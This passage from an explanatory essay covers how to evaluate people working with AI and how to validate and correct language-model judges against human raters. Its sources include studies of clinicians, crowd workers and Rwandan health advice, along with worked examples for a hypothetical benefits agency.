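The researchers also asked Llama 3, an openly available language model, to decide from the same inputs. Its decisions also included more needless cash bail than the judge's. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since the researchers tried one prompt on one model that is now old. The judge could also learn things at the hearing that were missing from the model's inputs.

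In the meta-analysis, combinations of people and AI tended to show gains when people were better than the AI. In this trial, the judge was better than the AI, but the recommendations still brought no clear benefit. The trial analysis covers only about 40% of the cases, and the researchers present it as an illustration of their method. A small benefit is still possible, and spillover could have hidden part of it.

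The definition of a right decision is also limited, because it depends only on what a person would do if released on a signature. Cash bail therefore counts as correct for anyone who would have offended after such a release, even if bail would not have stopped them.

### Assisted clinicians against the model

Medical studies can avoid the problem of hidden outcomes by using cases with a known diagnosis. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two such studies, in which clinicians judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without an AI. They scored 8,723 judgements across six settings, each as one minus its Brier score, so higher is better. The table shows the average difference in score between assisted clinicians and each alternative, with standard errors in brackets.

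| Setting | Against clinicians alone | Against the model alone |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray, design 2, no patient history | +0.0056 (0.0026) | −0.0175 (0.0055) |
| X-ray, design 2, with history | +0.0024 (0.0031) | −0.0143 (0.0063) |
| X-ray, design 3, no history | +0.0185 (0.0073) | −0.0246 (0.0091) |
| X-ray, design 3, with history | +0.0106 (0.0076) | −0.0157 (0.0073) |
| Melanoma, AI support | +0.0836 (0.0107) | −0.0206 (0.0108) |
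| Melanoma, AI with explanations | +0.0713 (0.0107) | −0.0328 (0.0108) |

In every setting, assisted clinicians did better than clinicians alone and worse than the model. A hospital that compared only assisted and unassisted clinicians would have concluded that the combination was the best choice. Chance could easily explain the gains over unassisted clinicians in the two X-ray settings with patient history. The gaps between assisted clinicians and the model are about two to three times their standard errors, so they are fairly convincing, but the six settings come from only two studies and aren't independent confirmations.

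Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once and may have remembered it. The Brier score gives the same penalty to a missed melanoma and a false alarm if the predicted probabilities were equally far off, although the two errors matter differently to a patient. These results therefore justify testing the model alone, with errors weighted realistically by their harm to patients, but do not yet justify removing the clinician.

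People working with AI can also clearly outperform both people alone and AI alone. Khosravi and Huo cite a programming benchmark designed for collaboration, on which an AI agent alone solved 0.67% of tasks, people alone solved 18.89%, and people with the agent solved 31.11%.

### Choosing which cases to repeat

Once people and AI are working together, an organisation sees only their joint results. To find out how either would have done alone, it has to repeat some of the work. A clinician might read a scan again without the model, or an AI agent might redo a programming task without the engineer. Khosravi and Huo call this a replay, and their method, TEAM-DESIGN, is for choosing which tasks to replay on a limited budget.

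The organisation first runs a small pilot in which people, the AI and the combination all do the same tasks. For every later task, TEAM-DESIGN calculates one probability of a replay by a person alone and another of a replay by the AI alone:

*q* = √(λ*s* / (η*d*²*c*))

- *s* is the expected squared error when the pilot data are used to predict the result of that replay.
- *d* is the combination's estimated lead over that alternative, beyond any lead the organisation requires, with a small adjustment to keep it above zero.
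- *c* is the cost of the replay.
- λ divides the effort between the two comparisons, and η keeps spending within the budget.

The method also keeps every probability between a chosen minimum and 1. Replays are more likely when they cost less, when the result is hard to predict, and when the combination's lead is small. Suppose the squared error in predicting an unassisted caseworker's result is nine times as large for claims with irregular income as for ordinary claims. All else being equal, claims with irregular income are then three times as likely to go to a second caseworker, for example 45% of them instead of 15%. The comparison with the chatbot alone needs no replays, because its recommendation is already on file for every claim.

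For each task, the analyst predicts how the person or AI would have done alone. If the task was replayed, she corrects the prediction by the observed error divided by *q*, the probability of a replay. When *q* is 15%, this multiplies the error by almost seven, to make up for the similar tasks that nobody replayed. The estimate stays right on average even if the predictions from the pilot are poor, though poor predictions make it noisier.

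To conclude that the combination beats both people alone and AI alone, the organisation needs the lower confidence limit of each lead to be above the required minimum. Because both comparisons have to succeed, making two of them doesn't increase the risk of a false claim.

In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, TEAM-DESIGN identified a successful combination 77.1% of the time. On the same budget, Neyman allocation, an established method based on uncertainty and cost but not the size of the lead, did so 65.1% of the time. When the comparisons were equally hard, TEAM-DESIGN did worse than Neyman allocation (39.1% against 44.4%).

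Khosravi and Huo also tried the method on the X-ray data, after shifting the average results to make the decision close. With a fifth of the full replay budget, its typical error was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. But the lead they were estimating was only about 0.01, so even the better estimate was too imprecise to settle the decision.

Replays also have practical limits. The second caseworker must not know the chatbot's advice or the original decision. She may also take less care over a claim that someone else has already settled, though the agency can reduce this risk by mixing replays with her ordinary claims.

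No choice of replays will put a combination that is clearly behind ahead of the AI alone. If the pilot is large enough to confirm that assisted caseworkers trail the chatbot by four points, their time would be better spent reviewing the 80 correct recommendations they overturned and finding out why they did so.

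## Combining human raters with model judges

The agency can have people, a model, or both do its evaluation, just as it can for its claims. Having two officers rate each of 300 replies takes 50 hours (the agency's figures are still invented). If the chatbot answers 30,000 questions a year, rating every reply this way would take 5,000 hours. The agency therefore considers a model judge, a language model that rates replies against the same rubric.

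Officers could correct the model judge's draft ratings. They could instead rate some replies without seeing the judge's ratings, so that the agency can check the judge's ratings against theirs. Or the judge could rate every reply while officers rate a random sample, which the agency uses to correct the judge's average rating.

### Correcting a model's draft

People asked to correct a model's draft labels tend to leave them as they are. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. In its main part, workers marked which of 20 themes appeared in each of 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination and health in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either listed under the excerpt or already highlighted on the form.

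Workers who saw the suggestions took 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the unaided group, though they also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. They felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the unaided group.

The majority of workers chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they did. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. With suggestions, workers applied one theme, basing decisions on data, to 19 excerpts instead of 4. An analyst who used the assisted labels would have thought that this motive for getting vaccinated was far more common.

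The researchers then scored GPT-4 against each set of majority labels, treating those labels as the right answers. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that were right with the share of the right labels that it found. GPT-4's labels were the same in both cases, but it averaged 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones.

Some of the assisted labels may have been better, because a worker looking through 20 themes can easily miss one. The study had no independent answer key, so we can't tell whether they were. Either way, people who have seen a model's answers can't provide a fair test of that model. The task was deliberately ambiguous, the workers were not experts and the models are now old, so the effect may be smaller for officers who check a date against a rule.

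Experience doesn't remove the problem. *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment on the staff who review recordings of the Duolingo English Test for cheating. Researchers attached false alerts for copied text to sessions in which nobody had cheated. The reviewers scored above 90% on their regular accuracy checks, yet upheld half of the false alerts.

Duolingo then told reviewers that an alert was only preliminary and that they had to find independent evidence in the video before upholding it. Reviewers rejected 71% of false alerts under the new instructions, up from 50%, but they also rejected 13% of genuine alerts, up from 9%. If both errors matter equally, the new instructions help only when more than 16% of alerts are false. A false accusation is arguably worse than a missed cheat, which would lower that threshold. The two sets of instructions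 were tested in successive studies without random assignment, so something else may also have changed.

If the agency does use drafts, it should plant some wrong ones and count how many the officers catch. It should also ask for each judgement separately. Lee gives the example of a detector that flags a hearing aid as headphones. A reviewer who rejects the alert to protect the test taker also seems to report that there was nothing to detect. Similarly, an officer might overrule a judge that had correctly flagged a missing deadline, because the citizen had already applied and no longer needed it. The form should have separate questions for whether the judge was right about the deadline and whether the reply should pass.

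### Letting people write the criteria

In *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, Dietz of the University of New Hampshire raises another objection to correcting drafts. Developers often feed people's corrections back to the judge as examples, so if people mostly approved the judge's mistakes, the judge learns from its own errors.

She also sees problems with asking people to rate long answers unaided. Blind rating prevents anchoring, but a single score for a long answer is hard to produce and interpret, and people's criteria shift as they read. She prefers to have experts decide which pieces of information a good answer needs, have a model search the answers for those pieces, and then have experts audit the results.

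The agency already has most of what it needs to combine human raters with a model judge. Its advisers realised that some claimants need an identity number, which no judge working from the old rubric would have looked for. Once the rubric includes the number, a model is well suited to the repetitive work of checking thousands of replies for it.

The essay argues for this division of work but doesn't test it, and the model can still make mistakes when it searches. It might misjudge a reply that mentions an identity number without saying that the citizen needs one before she applies. The agency still needs blind ratings from officers to find out how often the judge gets such replies wrong. Answering narrow yes/no questions should be easier for the officers than giving the holistic scores that Dietz criticises.

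### Checking the judge against blind ratings

*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared how five model judges and six clinicians in Rwanda rated answers to questions that community health workers had written to simulate requests for advice. The paper reports 524 question–answer pairs, but each question had five or six answers, so there were about 3,000 answers in all. Two clinicians rated each answer from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including possible harm and understanding of the local context, then discussed any scores that differed by more than a point.

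A judge counted as equivalent to the clinicians on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The best judge, Claude 4.1 Opus, met this standard on four criteria. GPT-5 usually gave lower scores than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually gave higher ones. The judges gave almost every answer a perfect score for avoiding demographic bias, but the clinicians found bias in some answers.

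Combining model judges helped little. A weighted average of three models was equivalent on five criteria, but the researchers had chosen the weights to match these same clinicians' scores, so this average might do worse on new answers. A plain average of all five models was equivalent on only one criterion.

Even four out of 11 may overstate the equivalence, because the test compares only averages. If clinicians gave an average of 4 for clear communication, a judge that gave every answer a 4 would count as equivalent on that criterion without telling good answers from bad. Agreement on individual answers was low. The average weighted kappa was 0.22 between a judge and a clinician, 0.32 between two clinicians and 0.53 between two judges. Like the models that rated paediatric advice, the judges agreed with one another more than with people, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human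 check.

The clinicians' scores were also an imperfect standard. The team didn't keep the scores from before the discussions, so nobody can tell how well the model judges would match a clinician working alone. The team also dropped 18 cases in which the clinicians couldn't resolve their differences, and those may have been the hardest to judge.

Model judges may do better with narrower criteria. Williams and colleagues contrast their results with HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which clinicians wrote specific criteria for each case and the judge marked each one as met or unmet. OpenAI reported that GPT-4.1 matched people on all 34 criteria examined. The two studies differ in many other ways, but the contrast fits Dietz's argument for having experts spell out what an answer needs.

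As with human raters, a correlation doesn't show how strict a judge is. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, yet the average scores of the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart.

### Whose ratings the judge should match

When human raters disagree, a team has to decide whose ratings to compare the model judge with. In *Project KALEIDOSCOPE*, Tan, Jaggi and colleagues (2026) built an evaluation tool for public-sector chatbots in Singapore. To develop it, they had two annotators each rate 108 answers on 14 qualities. They measured each judge's agreement with each annotator separately and averaged the results, rather than merging the two sets of ratings into a consensus.

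Comparing a model judge with each human rater separately keeps disagreements that a consensus label would remove, but averaging the results can still hide them. Suppose an agency compares two judges with two of its officers. One judge agrees with the first officer on 95% of replies and with the second on 65%, while the other judge agrees with each on 80%. Both average 80%, but the first judge has mostly reproduced one officer's view. The agency should report both figures for each judge, along with how often the officers agree with each other. In a different case where two officers agree on only 80% of replies, a judge that agrees with each of them on 80% is doing about as well as a third officer.

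Agreement also varied by criterion, so each one needs its own check. When one prompt covered eight qualities of style, the best kappa ranged from 0.82 for bias to 0.17 for coherence. Giving the judge a separate prompt for empathy raised kappa from 0.49 to 0.56. But the team chose the best combination of model and prompt on the same 108 answers, so part of that gain may be due to chance.

In the finished tool, a judge's ratings count only if its F1 score, averaged over the possible labels, is above 0.5. This threshold is low, because on a yes/no criterion that half the replies meet, a judge that guessed at random would pass about half the time. The tool tries three judges, and if all three guessed at random, at least one would pass about seven times in eight. Tan and colleagues do advise teams to choose a threshold that suits their own risks.

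The tool also shows reviewers a judge's draft labels before they enter their own. To reduce anchoring, reviewers must choose a label themselves and can't just click "approve". Schroeder's crowd workers also had to choose their own labels, but they still followed GPT-4's suggested themes when these were listed under the excerpt. If the same happens here, judges will meet the threshold partly because reviewers copied a judge.

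Agreement between people and a judge also doesn't show that the criteria are good. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) tested its criteria separately. The benchmark measures whether a chatbot acts on needs that a user has implied but not stated, much as the benefits chatbot should warn a woman who mentions that she lost her job seven weeks ago. A model writes the criteria before the chatbot answers, and another instance of the same model applies them.

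For one type of need, which arises once the user's task is finished, the researchers had a model write answers with and without seeing the criteria. People preferred the answers written with the criteria in 80% of 144 comparisons, excluding ties. This is good evidence that the criteria reward something people want, but little evidence of how accurately the judge applies them.

### When several ratings are defensible

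So far, a disagreement between the judge and an officer has counted against the judge. That is reasonable when the question is about a deadline, but some questions have more than one defensible answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that the usual agreement check can select the wrong judge on such questions.

Suppose the agency wants to know whether replies might discourage people from claiming. Officers must answer "yes" or "no" for 100 replies, and two model judges do the same.

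| Replies | Defensible answers | Officers' answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Only "no" | No | No | No |
| 20 | Only "yes" | Yes | Yes | "Yes" for 10, "no" for 10 |
| 40 | Either | No | Yes | No |

Judge B agrees with the officers on 90 replies and judge A on only 60, so the agency would choose B. But B gives indefensible answers for ten discouraging replies, and A never gives an indefensible answer. A agrees with the officers less often only because it resolves the doubtful cases differently.

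If every officer answers "no", the agency can't tell from those answers alone whether the officers think "no" is the only reasonable answer or think either answer is reasonable but prefer "no". The agency can find out by letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. The paper calls the selected answers a response set. The agency could also add the option "could be either" and tell raters when to use it.

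The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports experiments with nine models on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen by the usual method performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets, though the typical gap may be much smaller.

The size of the loss may also depend on assumptions about what raters would have accepted. The early version used existing ratings of toxic comments, in which raters had given only one answer, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". When they raised the assumed share from 20% to 30%, the best judge for deciding which comments to filter changed from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Mistral Small. A team that collects response sets from its own raters doesn't have to make this assumption.

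Even with response sets, the agency needs a rule for counting the doubtful replies. If it counts only clear cases, 20% of the replies are discouraging. If it counts every reply that someone could reasonably find discouraging, the figure is 60%. The head of benefits has to choose between these definitions before anyone can say which judge estimates the rate better.

### Correcting the judge's average

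Once the agency has a judge that it has checked, it can let the judge rate everything and use officers to measure its error. For any reply, the officers' rating equals the judge's rating plus the difference between the two. The same is true of averages. The agency knows the judge's average for all replies because the judge has rated them all. It doesn't know the average difference for all replies, but it can estimate it from a random sample that officers also rate:

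estimated pass rate = judge's rate on all replies + (officers' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 90% of the year's 30,000 replies. On a random sample of 300, it passes 91% and the officers pass 84%. The judge is seven points too lenient on the sample, so the agency subtracts seven points from the judge's overall rate. The estimate is 90% + (84% − 91%) = 83%. This is one point below the officers' own 84% because the judge rated the sample slightly better than the full set.

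This is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, a set of methods for combining a few human ratings with many model ratings. How much the judge improves the estimate depends on how often it disagrees with the officers on individual replies.

| | Officers pass | Officers fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 246 | 27 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 21 |

The officers and the judge disagree on 33 of the 300 replies, or 11%. The variance of the difference between their ratings is 0.11 − 0.07² = 0.105, which gives the corrected estimate a 95% margin of about ±3.7 points. The officers' ratings alone have a variance of 0.84 × 0.16 = 0.134, which gives a margin of ±4.1 points. Using the judge therefore improves the estimate about as much as having officers rate another 84 replies.

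If the officers and the judge disagreed on more than about 14% of replies, with the same seven-point gap, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the officers' ratings alone. An analyst can guard against this by starting from the officers' 84% and adding only part of the judge's adjustment. With these counts, the best weight is about 0.68, which gives 84% + 0.68 × (90% − 91%) = 83.3%, with a margin of ±3.5 points.

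The correction fixes the average but not the individual ratings. The judge caught only 21 of the 48 replies that the officers failed, so a team using it to find bad replies would miss more than half of them.

### What the sample must be like

The correction is reliable only if officers rate a random sample of the replies that the judge rated, without seeing the judge's ratings. If the agency samples urgent questions more often than others, it has to weight them back to their true share in both sample averages. Officers must also rate every reply in the sample, because skipping difficult ones will make the judge look more accurate than it is.

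Officers who review only the replies that the judge fails, which seem most likely to need attention, will miss any bad replies that it passes. In the sample above, they would have reviewed 27 replies and overturned six verdicts, raising the pass rate from 91% to 93%. The officers' own pass rate was 84%, because they also failed 27 replies that the judge had passed.

A team might instead send people the items that a model finds hard to judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 small open models with eight people who had rated 1,600 news summaries. An item counted as hard when its ratings were far from what its quality and the raters' strictness would predict. How hard an item was for people was almost unrelated to how hard it was for models (a correlation of 0.15). Models had more trouble judging whether a summary was consistent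 with its article, and people had more trouble judging coherence.

Text features such as length partly predicted which items were easy for people but hard for models, so a team could send those items to people. However, this measure of difficulty only shows how erratic the ratings are, so it can't establish whether the people or the models are right. Different items may also be hard for larger models. The agency can use a list of such items to choose which replies to review again, but it still needs a random sample to estimate the pass rate.

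An overall correction can also be badly wrong for a particular group. Suppose 20% of questions come from people writing in a second language, and the judge is 27 points too lenient on replies to them and 2 points too lenient on the rest, an average of 7. Subtracting 7 points everywhere would leave the second-language pass rate 20 points too high. In Rwanda, four of the five judges matched the clinicians less closely in Kinyarwanda than in English, although the evidence for one of them was uncertain. The agency therefore needs a large enough sample from every group it plans to report on.

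The judge's version, prompt and settings must be the same for the sample and the full set. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that average scores shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points out of 1,000. Suppose the agency's old judge passed 90% of a set of replies and a new version passes 85% of the same set. If the agency kept subtracting seven points, it would report a fall from 83% to 78% even though the chatbot hadn't changed.

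The agency can detect this without collecting new ratings by running both versions on the 300 replies that officers have already rated. In Sunkavalli's study, a fixed set of 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts, and calibrating on 30 to 100 essays with human scores removed most of the error that calibration could remove. Averaging repeated scores from one model made them more stable but didn't make them accurate. The human scores came from essay-correction websites that didn't identify the markers, so calibration brought the models' scores into line with an uncertain standard.

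Officers also have to rate a fresh sample from time to time, because the chatbot may start making mistakes that don't appear in the old replies. If the agency uses the old sample to improve the judge's prompt, it also needs new replies for the correction, just as it kept the pilot replies out of the main study.

### Cost and shared errors

When an evaluation needs human raters anyway, adding a model judge can cost more than having people rate more replies, even though the judge costs far less per answer. In Rwanda, the most expensive judge cost about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician. At those prices, running the judge on 30,000 replies would cost $3,600. Having clinicians rate 84 more replies would give the same precision for about $770.

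The agency could instead run the judge on a random 3,000 replies, including the 300 that officers rate. That would cost $360, and the margin would still be about ±3.7 points. The judge would then be worth using, though the saving would be modest. It would be much more useful if it agreed with officers more often, or if the agency also used it to search for particular faults. The agency doesn't need a judge for the launch decision, because officers already rate all 300 replies.

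Combining the officers' ratings with the judge's gives a cheaper estimate of the officers' verdict, but it doesn't correct the officers' own mistakes. If the officers and the judge both pass a reply that ignores the exception for seasonal workers, the difference between their ratings is zero and the correction leaves the mistake in place. Guerdan and colleagues make a similar point about questions with several defensible answers. Forcing raters to choose one answer hides information, and the correction doesn't restore it.

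People and models share some preferences. In the Rwandan study, the clinicians and all five judges gave higher scores to longer answers, and three judges did so much more strongly than the clinicians. A correction would remove those three judges' extra leniency towards long answers but keep the clinicians' preference for length. The clinicians also tended to favour answers written by other clinicians, which may be bias, or those answers may have suited local practice better.

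Planted errors can reveal mistakes that officers and the judge have in common. Suppose the agency deletes the deadline from 200 replies and gives the copies to officers and to the judge. The officers miss 12 of the deletions and the judge misses 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have about one miss in common. If they have eight in common, the judge catches only four of the officers' 12 misses, and the agency shouldn't count it as an independent second rater.
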